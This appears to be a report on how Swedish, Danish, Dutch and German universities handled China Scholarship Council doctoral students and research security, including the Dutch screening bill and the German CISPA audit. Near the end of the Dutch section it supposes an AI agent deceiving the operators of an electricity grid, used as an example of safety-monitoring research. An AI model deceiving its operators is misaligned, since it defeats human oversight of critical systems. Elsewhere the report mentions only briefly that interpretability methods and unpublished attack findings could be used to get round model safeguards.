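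KTH conceded within weeks. It had already paused recruitment for 2025 when its Faculty Council advised the president on 9 October to wind up the agreement. KTH's *Beslut om svar till Universitetskanslersämbetet angående tillsynsrapport om utländsk stipendiefinansiering* (2024), the formal decision of 19 November, ends the admission of new doctoral students under the existing CSC agreement on the grounds that UKÄ had questioned whether universities could see the terms. Klackenberg (2024) adds in KTH's news report, *No new doctoral students within CSC*, that the halt also covered visiting doctoral students and removed more than ten doctoral projects from the next round, and that the agreement would expire in 2025. Östlund called this a good solution that would allow KTH to make future agreements more transparent.

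In the same decision, KTH disputed UKÄ's reading of the law. The second exception covers EU-funded programmes "or other collaborations", and KTH said the government had added those words after KTH wrote to it about scholarship agreements. According to a ministry memorandum of April 2018, the change was meant to exempt collaborations with reasonable terms. KTH complained that UKÄ never mentioned the memorandum in its report. The objection is serious because, if "other collaborations" includes agreements with foreign state funders, the CSC programme could qualify, and its legality would depend only on whether the terms were known and reasonable. KTH stopped because of a lack of transparency, so it could still make this argument for a later agreement.

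The pause removed few doctoral places. The agreement allowed KTH up to 50 full doctoral students a year, but in 2024 KTH used only 12 of those places and admitted several hundred doctoral students in all. Those 12 were spread across an entire engineering university, so few, if any, are likely to have worked on AI safety. An applicant from China who wants to study interpretability at KTH can still compete for a salaried position, but the research group must then fund a full salary instead of a supplement.

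Visiting students may be the greater loss to joint research. They stay enrolled in China and come for six to twelve months, so a rule about whom a Swedish university must employ as a doctoral student does not obviously apply to them. After they go home, the host can keep writing papers with their research group. A physicist said in a later survey that refusing visiting CSC students "largely downsizes our collaboration with Chinese partners".

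### Rising output and frustrated researchers

*Swedish research collaborations with China still increasing, but politically more difficult* (Mo Welin and Sundqvist, 2025), a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, reports that all Swedish institutions had paused their work with the China Scholarship Council (CSC) by 2025. Its cited sources for this mainly cover Karolinska and KTH, so the claim is less certain for smaller hosts such as Luleå University of Technology.

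The number of papers in the Web of Science database with at least one author at a Swedish institution and one at a Chinese institution rose from 194 in 2001 to about 5,088 in 2024. Many of those papers also had authors from other countries. The number with authors only in Sweden and China rose from 119 to 1,663. Growth was slowing, but collaboration had not declined as it had between China and the United States. At KTH, 18.3 per cent of all publications from 2021 to 2025 had a co-author in China, the highest share of any Swedish university.

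In the spring of 2025 they also sent an online questionnaire to 473 researchers in Sweden who had published with someone in China between 2021 and 2024, and 96 (20 per cent) answered. Nine in ten respondents worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, more than half were professors, and 30 per cent were born in China. Eighty-nine per cent agreed fully or partly that their own cooperation with China had worked well, and 57 per cent agreed that political obstacles had reduced cooperation between the two countries.

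About 55 of the 96 respondents, or 57 per cent, saw political obstacles. If the 96 were a random sample of the 473, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. But people chose whether to reply, and no formula corrects for that. If the other 377 all disagreed, the true figure would be 12 per cent, and if they all agreed, it would be 91 per cent. The same calculation for satisfaction gives a range of 18 to 98 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but only assumptions about the people who didn't reply can narrow the range.

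Mo Welin and Sundqvist estimated from names that 37 per cent of the people they contacted had a Chinese background, and concluded that such researchers were neither much over- nor under-represented among the replies. They could not check for attitudes in this way, and they concede that researchers who had run into political trouble may have been keener to answer. The satisfaction figure is probably biased upwards, because everyone contacted had a recent joint paper. Someone whose project collapsed before publication, or who gave up on China in 2019, would not have received the questionnaire. Mo Welin and Sundqvist also estimate that the 473 include a very high proportion of the researchers in Sweden who work with China, which is hard to reconcile with more than 5,000 joint papers in a single year.

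The survey is better evidence that certain problems exist than of how common they are. One respondent reported that four good candidates in a year had failed a "security check" applied only to Chinese applicants. Another said that the university had cancelled every collaboration with the Seven Sons of National Defence without looking at the research, and called this a "witch hunt". A respondent in mathematics or computer science reported being unable to invite a former colleague from China. These complaints concern security screening, which Swedish universities handle separately from the decision on CSC funding. Respondents were also worried about China, with 34 per cent thinking that scholars in such collaborations risked unjust surveillance by the Chinese authorities and 39 per cent that voicing political views could harm their cooperation.

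Most respondents thought cooperation had shrunk, even though the number of joint papers was still rising. Mo Welin and Sundqvist suggest several explanations, including that output would have grown faster without the obstacles, that individual researchers quietly continue after their universities cancel formal agreements, and that a decline has not yet appeared in the publication counts. The CSC pause will almost certainly affect those counts only after a delay, because a student who started at Karolinska in 2021 could still have been publishing in 2025, and the last group at KTH will be working until about 2028. The 2024 figures therefore cannot be used to measure the pause's effect. They also don't separate AI, let alone AI safety, from other subjects.

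### The same decision in Denmark

Aarhus University acted faster than KTH and without a ruling from a regulator. Omnibus' *AU investigates whether PhD students from China are subject to unreasonable contractual* reports that the Danish university suspended CSC admissions in February 2023, after journalists asked it about the Lund case. Senior management made the suspension permanent on 8 March 2023, according to Omnibus' *AU stops admitting PhD students from China who have signed allegiance*. The 46 CSC students already there and those who held an offer could still finish.

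Brian Vinter, vice-dean for research at the faculty that had 33 of the 46 students, said the decision concerned the students' personal freedom and freedom of research and had "nothing to do with security policy". Chinese citizens could still apply for advertised doctoral posts. His faculty did run security checks on applicants from certain countries, but under a different policy. Vinter admitted the faculty had not read all of its students' contracts and had assumed they resembled those reported in the press.

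Anders Henriksen, head of counterintelligence at Denmark's security service, warned that CSC scholars were especially vulnerable to pressure to act for the Chinese state. The Chinese embassy called the press reports a malicious distortion. The University of Copenhagen, which had 139 of the at least 239 CSC scholars in Denmark, also stopped admitting them. One of its CSC students, Xin Qian, was upset by the decision and told Uniavisen, in *PhD student on controversial Chinese contract*, "I feel completely free". Henriksen's warning and Xin Qian's experience are compatible, because officials can leave most scholars alone and still use the contract to pressure the few who matter to the state.

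### Agreements with military-linked universities

Nordin and Peterstam (2026) raised the security question again in *Sweden*, a study linked to the Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP) in Stockholm. They asked 29 public universities and three private or non-profit institutions for their agreements with Chinese partners. Swedish law gives everyone a right to see such documents at public universities. Nordin and Peterstam found 159 agreements at 25 institutions and compared the partners with a list of Chinese universities that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates by their military ties.

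Of the 159 agreements, 41 were with partners rated high or very high risk. Three involved the Seven Sons and paired Beijing Institute of Technology with Linköping University, Harbin Institute of Technology with KTH, and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics with University West.

The ratings describe the partner institution, not the joint work. Most of the agreements were general commitments to exchange students and staff, and those that named a department more often named one in law, business, languages or medicine than in engineering. Some universities sent only part of what the researchers had requested, and at least 25 links were based on old agreements that had expired and been renewed, with later changes unclear. The count probably misses much of the sensitive research, because individual scientists start many Swedish-Chinese projects without a central agreement. Nordin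 and Peterstam think the most sensitive collaborations show up in joint technical publications.

Universities would also struggle to trace the people involved. Swedish institutions generally do not record a student's nationality or home university, for legal and privacy reasons. If someone from a high-risk Chinese university enrols elsewhere in Europe and then comes to Sweden on exchange, the records list them as a student of the European university.

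The study had at least one quick consequence. In April 2026 ISDP relayed a Swedish radio report that KTH would not renew its agreement with Harbin, a partner university that researchers had singled out for its military ties. KTH had already given up the CSC over the terms of its scholarship.

Neither KTH nor Karolinska has rejected cooperation with China altogether. Xinhua's *Cooperation with China important for Europe's competitiveness* (2026) quotes KTH's president, Anders Söderholm, calling cooperation with China "essential". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in April 2026 that a Karolinska representative had expressed interest in joint training programmes. Both accounts come from the Chinese state, and neither announces the scholarship's return. KTH still describes its programme as temporarily paused, but the agreements behind both programmes were due to end in 2025, so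 restarting either programme would require a new agreement.

In May 2025 the Swedish government asked the Swedish Research Council to develop national guidelines for international collaboration, and some universities have left existing agreements unchanged while they wait. That year the heads of several leading universities publicly argued for more cooperation with China in less sensitive fields, such as sustainability, resource scarcity and the green transition. They did not list AI safety among their examples, so it is unclear to researchers in that field whether it counts as less sensitive.

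## The Netherlands: from university refusals to a screening law

In the summer of 2023 about 2,200 doctoral students in the Netherlands were living on grants from the China Scholarship Council (CSC), 242 of them at Delft University of Technology. Several universities have since stopped or restricted admitting CSC-funded students. Dutch universities worried about both money and security, whereas the Swedish argument was mostly about working conditions. The government also drafted a law under which it would vet individual researchers in sensitive fields, including AI. In June 2026 the education minister concluded that the draft was not feasible, and the Netherlands still has no such law.

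### What the Clingendael study found

The national figure comes from a February 2024 study by d'Hooghe and Martin for the Clingendael Institute. The education ministry commissioned it after members of parliament asked how many CSC students there were and what they worked on. The study also covered what universities gained and risked, what their contracts with the CSC contained, and whether any department depended on the students.

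D'Hooghe and Martin sent questionnaires to 13 universities and to the national research institutes, and all but one institute supplied data. They then interviewed representatives of every university, usually people the university had chosen. Of the 2,197 CSC students they counted, 1,145 were in technology, engineering, mathematics and the natural sciences, 602 in medicine, 244 in the social sciences, and about 200 in the humanities, business and law. They treat the first group as working in fields strategically important to both countries. But that group includes biologists and agricultural scientists, and they don't count computer scientists separately, so their figures don't show how many CSC students worked on AI.

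A department can depend on the CSC for money, or on CSC students for their work and their access to Chinese data and facilities. D'Hooghe and Martin used a CSC share of 15 per cent of all doctoral students as a warning level for both kinds of dependence. The average across the universities was 5.7 per cent. Eleven faculties and departments were above the warning level, and a few of these exceeded 20 per cent, including some in strategically sensitive areas. Their representatives accepted that such numbers carried a risk but denied being dependent. One said that output would fall if the students stopped coming, "but we would not collapse". The representatives have an interest in defending their own department's intake, though the low average supports their view for universities as a whole.

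The interviewees also described what they would lose. Some CSC students had provided access to Chinese data, equipment and research networks, and former students regularly reached important positions at leading Chinese universities. The interviewees were discussing science in general, not AI safety.

The count leaves out students enrolled at Chinese universities who come for only part of their research. It also leaves out Chinese doctoral students with other funding or a Dutch salary, who outnumber the CSC students at some institutions. For privacy reasons, some universities did not give exact numbers for groups smaller than five, and d'Hooghe and Martin published no figures for individual universities, so outsiders can't see which departments have the high shares.

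D'Hooghe and Martin did not recommend ending the programme. They advised the government to tell universities in which fields to work with CSC students, to support joint talks with the CSC (at European level if possible), to publish translations of CSC documents, and to help departments find other funding. They also wanted universities to prepare for the programme to stop suddenly, for example after a military crisis over Taiwan.

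### Money and security as reasons to refuse

Some faculties had stopped accepting these scholars before the study came out. D'Hooghe and Martin list the science, medical and dental faculties of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the medical and dental faculties of the University of Amsterdam, two schools of Erasmus University Rotterdam, and various faculties at Delft and Utrecht. Some acted mainly because the stipend was too low, and others because of both the stipend and security concerns. The study mentions none that acted on security grounds alone.

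Two whole universities followed in 2024. Eindhoven University of Technology ended its CSC programme just before the summer, and Maastricht University then decided not to renew its contract. Delta's *Eindhoven and Maastricht suspend PhD programmes for Chinese students* reports that both gave money as the official reason. The CSC paid €1,350 a month, but the immigration service required an income of at least €1,613 for a visa. Groningen makes up the difference, but Eindhoven and Maastricht do not, and Maastricht said it wanted to avoid trouble with the tax authorities. Its rector also called the loyalty pledges a "point of concern".

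The financial reason is genuine, since a student who can't show enough income can't get a visa. But the gap was only €263 a month, or about €12,600 over four years, which is about a sixth of the €77,400 that a Dutch university receives for a completed doctorate, before costs. Unless the tax problem was serious, a university that badly wanted to keep the programme could probably have found the money, as Groningen did. The low stipend may therefore have been the easiest reason to give in public for a decision that was also based on other worries, though neither university has said so.

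A university that had stopped accepting CSC scholars only because of money could start again if the CSC raised its stipend well above the visa threshold. D'Hooghe and Martin thought some universities and faculties might do so.

Delft has a narrower rule and refuses candidates with ties to the Seven Sons of National Defence. Because the rule concerns security, a higher stipend would not make them eligible. Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam, decided to continue with CSC students although other parts of Erasmus University had stopped. A Chinese applicant's chances can therefore depend on the city and even on the faculty.

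Politicians wanted a more uniform policy. Claire Martens, an MP for the VVD, a centre-right party then in government, asked the education minister, Eppo Bruins, which programmes gave access to sensitive information and should therefore bar Chinese students. Bruins had no list of such programmes. His predecessor, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had begun compiling one, but the government had postponed the work in May 2024.

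### How the screening bill would have worked

Dijkgraaf had announced in 2022 that the government would screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields. In April 2025, Bruins opened a public consultation on the Dutch government's bill, the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*. It would have required screening for people of any nationality before they could do research, teach, study or give technical support in a part of an institution where they would get access to sensitive technology.

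An annex lists the technologies in 21 groups, one of which is AI. The AI entry includes machine learning, deep learning, general-purpose AI, generative AI, natural language processing, reinforcement learning and expert systems. Very little current AI research falls outside those headings. Interpretability is not listed, but nearly all interpretability research concerns deep learning.

Under the bill, research on a listed technology would have been sensitive only if the technology was also widely usable in vital processes or in processes that affect national security, or potentially essential to the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services. The bill exempted experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental causes of phenomena, with no specific application in view, although the government could lift this exemption for a given technology.

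Each university would then have identified which of its courses, laboratories or research groups met this definition and reported them to the minister. It could have designated a group only if nobody outside that group had access to the sensitive technology, because screening a doctoral student achieves little if anyone else in the building can copy the data.

The person, not the university, would have applied for a decision. Justis, the screening agency of the justice ministry, was to carry out the checks on the education minister's behalf, using information from the applicant, the university, referees, immigration and criminal records, the intelligence services and public sources. The minister could consider only five things:

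- whether the person was under sanctions;
- personal conduct or circumstances that raised doubts about security;
- ties to, or influence from, a state that the minister had concrete reasons to believe was trying to acquire sensitive technology from Dutch institutions;
- criminal offences;
- failure to cooperate with the investigation.

A decision was due within four weeks, and the minister could add another four. This period was paused while an applicant supplied missing information. If the minister objected, the university could not let the person in, and risked a fine if it did. An appeal would have gone to the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, without a hearing in a district court first.

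The bill does not mention the CSC, but its explanatory memorandum describes states that pay for a scholar's place abroad and in return require the scholar to share findings or come home. CSC grants have similar terms, so a grant would probably have counted as a tie to the Chinese state. It would not have led automatically to a refusal, because the minister had to weigh it with everything else known about the person.

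According to the memorandum, the main concern is knowledge leaking during a project, before publication, which could let a foreign state get ahead. It also states that researchers in sensitive fields do not always publish all their data. This reasoning applies more strongly to chip manufacturing, the memorandum's worked example, than to research groups that release their code and results within months.

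### Objections, replies and the retreat of 2026

The government first planned to screen only people from outside the EU. It changed the plan because of advice from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the state's own lawyers, and told parliament that screening would apply regardless of nationality or right of residence (Rijksoverheid, 2025). The coalition that took office in 2026 nevertheless promised a screening law limited to researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU. Its education minister, Rianne Letschert, had to answer that such a limit would not hold up in court.

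Screening everyone removes the most obvious form of discrimination, but it also means screening Dutch and German researchers whom nobody was worried about. It may not end unequal treatment either, because a test of ties to particular states will mostly flag people from those states. D'Hooghe and Martin had heard concern about the stigmatisation of Chinese students and staff in all their interviews.

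Universities and research organisations also criticised the bill as unworkable. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) warned in its response, *Consultatie Wetsvoorstel Screening Kennisveiligheid* (2025), of disproportionate risks for the research sector and stressed the importance of a level playing field in Europe. TU Delft (2025) said that designating sensitive fields was impossible in practice. NWO-I, which runs the institutes of the national research funder NWO, found the bill neither proportionate nor workable as drafted.

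Letschert largely agreed. In Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a letter of 11 June, she told parliament that the broad screening failed all three of the government's tests of effectiveness, workability and proportionality. The bill had no precise way to determine where screening was needed, so it could have produced many more cases than necessary, overloaded the agencies and lengthened waiting times. If delays drove good researchers to other countries, she wrote, the measure would defeat its own purpose.

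Some of the problems in her letter are hard to fix by redrafting:

- Universities would have had to publish their designations, and so show a foreign intelligence service where to look. Letschert wants to move the task to the government, but had not yet worked out which body could do it.
- Deciding whether a given project is sensitive takes people who know the latest science, the security risks and the geopolitics. Such people are scarce and scattered across organisations, and the government could not yet bring them together.
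- The education inspectorate, which was to supervise the law, could not judge whether supervision was possible because terms such as "access" were too vague.
- A screened researcher may share a project with unscreened staff from a company, or with a partner university in a country that has no screening.

The expertise problem is especially serious for AI safety. A method for finding the internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests can help a developer strengthen those features or an attacker remove them. An official would need to understand the method well to judge which use matters more.

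Cost was another complaint. In *Vragen van het lid Heite*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers, Heite and Bruins (2025) discussed a press report that the law would cost universities tens of millions of euros. MPs in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, had earlier cited the universities' view that extra budgets averaging €67,000 each would probably not pay for the planned measures. The government has since offered considerably more. It paid out €17.6 million in late 2025 and, according to Rijksoverheid's *Aanpak Kennisveiligheid* (2026), has promised another €80 million up to 2031 for digital and physical protection. However, universities can also spend this on general cybersecurity, and Letschert expects the government's own costs under the bill to be well above earlier estimates.

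The bill did get some support. Justis said it could do the screening if the government changed the text on some points, provided secure premises and systems in time, and paid for the work. Letschert took the data protection authority's advice as a sign that the bill balanced security and privacy well. She also continued to argue that the government had to act, because the intelligence services still regard the threat from foreign states as high.

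Letschert is now studying a narrower version. Rijksoverheid's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026) informed parliament on 30 October that the analysis was under way. Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports that she wants a shorter list of technologies, may leave students out, and wants the rules for universities to match those for companies. As an alternative, she is considering a law that would require institutions to run their own access policies, without state screening. The KNAW and NWO welcomed the narrower approach but still saw risks to academic freedom and a risk of unintended discrimination. Letschert hopes to report on feasibility in the spring of 2027.

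The list in the 2025 bill included AI, but the fields that will remain on the next one have not been announced. AI is unlikely to be dropped altogether, given its military uses, but a shorter list could name particular applications instead of all of machine learning. Exempting students might not help CSC scholars much either. Vox describes the exemption as one for master's students, and CSC doctoral students do research even though Dutch universities don't employ them.

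### Screening without a law

In the meantime, universities do the screening themselves. Most have procedures for assessing foreign doctoral candidates, and they can consult a national advice desk, the Loket Kennisveiligheid, which combines expertise from several ministries and the intelligence services. The desk gave advice more than 640 times in four years. Letschert's letter on the wider policy cites a finding by the broadcaster NOS that hundreds of collaborations and job applications had fallen through on the advice of universities' own security teams. Neither number is broken down by field, so it is unclear how many cases involved AI.

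Those hundreds of cases suggest that access to Dutch research is still restricted even though the bill failed. Universities make the decisions, and some are stricter than others. Rejected applicants also lack the safeguards the bill would have given them, such as a closed list of criteria, a deadline and an appeal to the Council of State. The Netherlands does have binding checks under international sanctions, but they cover the transfer of certain knowledge to North Korea, Iran, Russia and Belarus, not to China.

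University checks also depend on applicants telling the truth about where they have worked. A study for the justice ministry's research centre found that Dutch institutions check identity documents at several stages but look less closely at CVs and references. This weakens any rule about the Seven Sons, because a candidate can leave a former employer off a CV. The government then asked the research organisation RAND to compare checks for identity and document fraud in the Netherlands, Australia, Germany and Sweden. It sent the results to parliament on 19 November (Rijksoverheid, *Rapport Identiteits- en documentfraude in de context van kennisveiligheid*, 2026).

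### The European Union's approach

In May 2024, EU governments adopted a Council recommendation that member states, funders and universities weigh the research security risks of international projects and recruitment. It does not single out any country. It is also not binding, so each member state can decide whether to screen individuals. The Dutch bill would have gone considerably further than the recommendation, but the current Dutch mix of guidelines, advice and self-regulation is close to it.

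The Netherlands has an interest in common rules, because if only Dutch universities screen, candidates can go to Belgium or Germany and knowledge can leak through partners there. In her letter on the wider policy, Letschert supports several EU steps. One is the European Commission's Research Security Monitor, published in February 2026, which presents some Dutch measures as good practice. Two others, a European centre of expertise and a shared platform for checking partners, are in preparation. She also backs research security measures in the planned European Research Area Act and in the EU's 2028–2034 research funding programme. The funding programme could have more effect than the recommendation, because universities that want the money have to accept its conditions.

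EU funding already steers cooperation with China away from AI. D'Hooghe and Martin report that Horizon Europe, the current programme, encourages joint research with China only in food, agriculture and biotechnology, and in climate and biodiversity. In 2023 the Commission also named AI as one of four technologies whose risks member states should assess first. These decisions give European groups little encouragement to study AI safety with Chinese partners, though neither decision was about safety.

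### One applicant under each approach

Suppose a computer science graduate from a Chinese university outside the Seven Sons applies for a doctorate in interpretability, to study how an open-weight language model stores facts. The applicant might come on a CSC grant or compete for a salaried post. The table covers the case where the host university's own security team has no objection.

| Approach | With a CSC grant | In a salaried post |
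|---|---|---|
| Groningen: supplement the stipend | Can start | Can start |
| Eindhoven and Maastricht: end the CSC programme | Cannot come through the programme | Can start |
| Delft: refuse candidates tied to the Seven Sons | Can start | Can start |
| The 2025 bill | Screened only if the group counts as sensitive; the grant would probably weigh against the applicant | Screened on the same condition, with no grant to weigh |
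| The EU recommendation | The university weighs the risk, including the grant | The university weighs the risk |

If the applicant had studied at Beihang instead, Delft's answer would change in both columns. Groningen, Eindhoven and Maastricht would have to rely on their security teams to notice the connection.

Under the bill, whether an applicant was screened would have depended more on the project than on the grant, and safety research close to practical use would have faced more obstacles than basic research on the same models. A study of how a model stores facts looks like fundamental research, so the applicant might have started without any screening. An open interpretability group would also have had trouble meeting the condition that outsiders have no access, since anyone can download the model and the group publishes its code. But a project to build a monitor that detects when an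 AI agent running part of the electricity grid is deceiving its operators has a specific application in a vital process, so the exemption would not have applied and the university would probably have had to designate the group.

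## Germany: the investigation of the CISPA research centre

Germany hosts more holders of China Scholarship Council (CSC) grants than the Netherlands. In 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg stopped accepting researchers whose only funding was a CSC grant. It argued that the CSC contract conflicted with the German constitution's guarantees of academic freedom and free speech, and it wanted to guard against espionage. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then the federal research minister, welcomed the decision and urged other institutions to review their ties with the council.

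The rule covers only people with no other funding, so a CSC scholarship holder with a second grant could still come and would be bound by the same contract. The rule also does little against espionage, since it doesn't apply to Chinese researchers on German salaries.

In 2026 the German debate moved from the scholarship to a single institute, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. CISPA studies computer security, privacy and AI, and belongs to the Helmholtz Association, a group of large state-funded research centres. The federal government pays 90 per cent of CISPA's budget and the state of Saarland pays the rest. Some of its researchers study how attackers can manipulate AI models and how developers can prevent it. This is robustness research, a part of AI safety. None of the Swedish, Danish or Dutch decisions was as closely related to AI safety as the CISPA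 case.

### Three years of warnings and one newspaper report

On 18 June 2026 the business daily Handelsblatt reported that CISPA worked so closely with scientists from China that sensitive data and know-how on AI and cybersecurity might have ended up in China. *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor* (Löw, 2026) summarises the newspaper's main evidence. In one research group on computer security, privacy and AI, 18 of the 19 members were of Chinese origin. Another, on machine learning and privacy, consisted entirely of Chinese scientists. Handelsblatt also pointed out that a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services when asked.

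The research ministry promised to clarify the matter quickly, and within days politicians from several parties had taken up the case. On 22 June the federal government and Saarland, as CISPA's shareholders, ordered an external special audit, which was conducted by a forensic team from the accounting firm KPMG. They also relieved Michael Backes, the founding director, of his operational duties until further notice, and CISPA's cooperation with China was put on hold.

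The ministry had known of possible problems for much longer. *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke et al., 2026), a list of 25 questions that Green members of parliament put to the government in August, reconstructs the earlier history from the ministry's own statements. These suggest that the security authorities told the ministry in 2023 that they still had concerns about CISPA. The ministry then asked for a research security strategy, and CISPA first presented one to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026, eight days before the Handelsblatt report. The government had already raised the prospect of about €45 million a year in extra funding on 2 June.

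This is a list of questions from an opposition party, so its framing is hardly neutral. But the dates reflect badly on both CISPA and the ministry. CISPA, which researches information security, took about three years to produce a plan for its own, and the ministry, which provided nearly all of its funding, let the delay continue. Asar and colleagues also asked whether the auditors would examine the ministry's conduct on the supervisory board.

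The government gave few answers for most of the summer. On 8 September it said the audit was meant to establish how far information had flowed from CISPA to China (Bundestag, *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum*, 2026). Nine days later it declined to give details about possible leakage, so as not to pre-empt the auditors (Bundestag, *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA*, 2026).

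### What the auditors found

KPMG delivered a 400-page report on 22 September, and the research minister, Dorothee Bär, briefed the parliamentary research committee the next day. The auditors concluded that CISPA had not adequately protected its data and trade secrets, and had cooperated and published with people and institutions from China they considered risky. They also found failings in the centre's management.

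The auditors found that access to the research network was so loose that security-relevant findings could have leaked at any time. They could neither confirm nor rule out that any had, because the data available at CISPA did not allow a reliable answer. The Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026) qualifies this second finding with the word "currently", which leaves room for later evidence.

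Bär told the committee that, figuratively speaking, the centre's doors had stood wide open. The science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda wrote in the heading of his account that there was no proof of leakage. Both are fair descriptions of the same finding, but either one alone would mislead a reader.

The audit did not answer the question the government had set for it, in large part because data were missing. Investigators who want to know whether someone copied a file two years ago need records of who logged in, what they opened and where they sent it. If an institute keeps poor records, even a very good forensic team can only describe what an intruder or a disloyal employee could have done. The audit cost the federal government about €1.7 million, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026), which cites a government answer to parliament.

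This also affects how reassuring the lack of proof is. As an invented example, suppose someone thought before the audit that there was a 50 per cent chance that sensitive knowledge had leaked. If CISPA's records would have revealed nine leaks out of ten, the auditors' failure to find one should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If the records would have revealed only one leak in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. Bär's account of the data suggests that CISPA was closer to the second case, so the audit should have done little to change anyone's estimate of whether a leak took place.

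Outsiders can't check any of this, because the full report is secret. Bär said that, after a legal review, the government had no choice but to classify it. Classification is defensible, because a detailed description of a security institute's weak points would help future attackers. But it also protects the ministry from questions about its supervision of the centre and stops other institutes from learning from CISPA's mistakes. When the research committee discussed the affair again on 7 October, its members again had to keep the discussion confidential. Ronzheimer (2026) calls this "galloping" secrecy in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*, a report for the newspaper taz that also records the opposition's objections.

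### Weak safeguards, risky partners and proof of transfer

Three different claims run together in the coverage of CISPA, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The claim that safeguards were weak has the best support. *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) quotes at length from Wiarda's account, according to which the centre's organisation and technical measures were "in no way" adequate to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad. The public has this only at second hand, but nobody involved seems to have disputed the state of the network. The problem also has little to do with Chinese staff. Criminals and the Russian intelligence services can exploit an open network too, so CISPA would have needed to close it whoever it employed.

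Ties to military-linked universities are harder to judge. Deutschlandfunk's *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026) reported in July that some CISPA researchers were alleged to have such ties, and the auditors' phrase about risky people and institutions suggests the same. But such a tie could be a first degree taken at Beihang ten years ago, a single paper written with somebody there, or a current post that involves reporting to the university. A current post is a much better reason for concern than an old degree. The public summary of the audit does not explain what made a partner risky.

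German institutions often look up partners in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's database of Chinese universities, which Nordin and Peterstam also used in Sweden. Some also consult American agencies' published lists. Asar and colleagues asked the government what other tools were in use. As in Sweden, a university's rating can't show whether a particular joint paper was sensitive.

The share of Chinese researchers is even weaker evidence, although it attracted the most attention. A group in which 18 of 19 members share a background is unusual. Even if six in ten suitable applicants had been Chinese, random hiring would produce such a lopsided group less than once in a thousand times. Journalists will have picked out the most striking groups at the centre, but that probably explains only part of the imbalance. The most likely explanation is supervisors' ordinary practice of hiring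 people whom their current students and former colleagues recommend. Asar and colleagues, who identify the group as Backes's own, asked what selection procedure had produced it.

Such a group carries risks. It may depend on one source of recruits, as d'Hooghe and Martin feared for some Dutch departments. If a consulate put pressure on one member, the others might be under similar pressure and less likely to report it. But the count is of people of Chinese origin, who could include German citizens, and neither origin nor a passport shows who pays a person or what they have done. The 2017 law applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help an employer tell a risky applicant from a harmless one. If the law were enough reason to exclude one person from AI security research, it would be enough to exclude all Chinese citizens.

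It is also unclear how far CISPA's case concerns state-sponsored scholars. Asar and colleagues asked how many of the centre's researchers the CSC had funded since 2019, and how the centre dealt with the duty of loyalty in those researchers' contracts. Löw's account of the audit gives no number. If most of the Chinese researchers were on German salaries, a rule like Erlangen's would have had almost no effect there.

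The questioners also asked whether two Chinese state research programmes, one of them for AI, had funded CISPA or groups connected with it, and what reporting duties or rights to the results came with the money. A joint paper that names one of the programmes would not prove that CISPA or the connected groups received its money, because papers usually list every author's funders, and the grant may have gone only to the co-author in China.

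There is no public proof of the last claim, that someone at CISPA passed sensitive knowledge to the Chinese state. The auditors did not establish that Backes or anyone else had done so.

### Is exchange a leak?

Backes left CISPA in September. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported his departure the day after Bär's briefing. He wrote on LinkedIn that people had different ideas of how research works. He added that someone should perhaps explain to the public that exchanging information is the main purpose of a scientific cooperation that both sides deliberately entered. He considered such exchanges neither a fault nor a breach of the rules.

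He has a point about the word "leakage". CISPA published papers with Chinese institutions, so knowledge passed between Saarbrücken and China in both directions, as it does with every joint paper. If ministers count that as leakage, the papers were enough to establish it without an audit, and the only way to prevent it is to stop working with China. The German government, the centre's main funder, had not forbidden such cooperation and had access to the papers, which were public.

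However, his argument applies only to what the partners agreed to share. It doesn't apply to a company's trade secrets or to files that belong to a colleague in another group, which are what the auditors said CISPA had failed to protect. It also doesn't apply to findings that haven't been published yet. Researchers who find a weakness in a product normally tell the manufacturer first and publish only once there has been time to repair it. It is good practice to do the same with a new way to get round an AI model's safeguards. During those weeks or months the finding is very useful to an attacker, and an institute that studies attacks will always have some findings at that stage. An open network is therefore a more serious failing at CISPA than at an institute whose unpublished work is of little use to attackers.

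Backes's defence therefore largely does not address Bär's accusation, because he spoke about cooperation and she spoke about access to the network. They disagree only on the finding about risky partners, which concerns whether CISPA chose its partners carefully enough. The evidence on that is in the classified report.

Politicians from several parties supported the minister or wanted to go further. Security specialists from the Christian Democrats and the Greens had already voiced concern in June (*Sicherheitspolitiker besorgt über China-Kooperation von Cispa*, 2026). In August Claudia Eckert, who advises Chancellor Friedrich Merz on innovation, called for clear rules for professors and universities in sensitive fields such as drone research (*Kanzlerberaterin will höhere Sicherheitsstandards in der Forschung*, 2026). After the audit, Social Democrats, Christian Democrats and Greens demanded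 a nationwide review of research security (*Politiker fordern Sicherheitschecks für Forschungseinrichtungen*, 2026).

Alicia Hennig, a China specialist at the Institute for Security and Development Policy, gave a reason why such rules might be necessary. In an interview accompanying the institute's *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security* (2026), she described some inertia among academics in dealing with geopolitical risk, and connected it with the ideal of open science still prevalent among them. CISPA's three years without a strategy fit her description well. But the ministry showed similar inertia, and a commitment to open science is unlikely to explain that.

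### The ten-point plan and the Science Council

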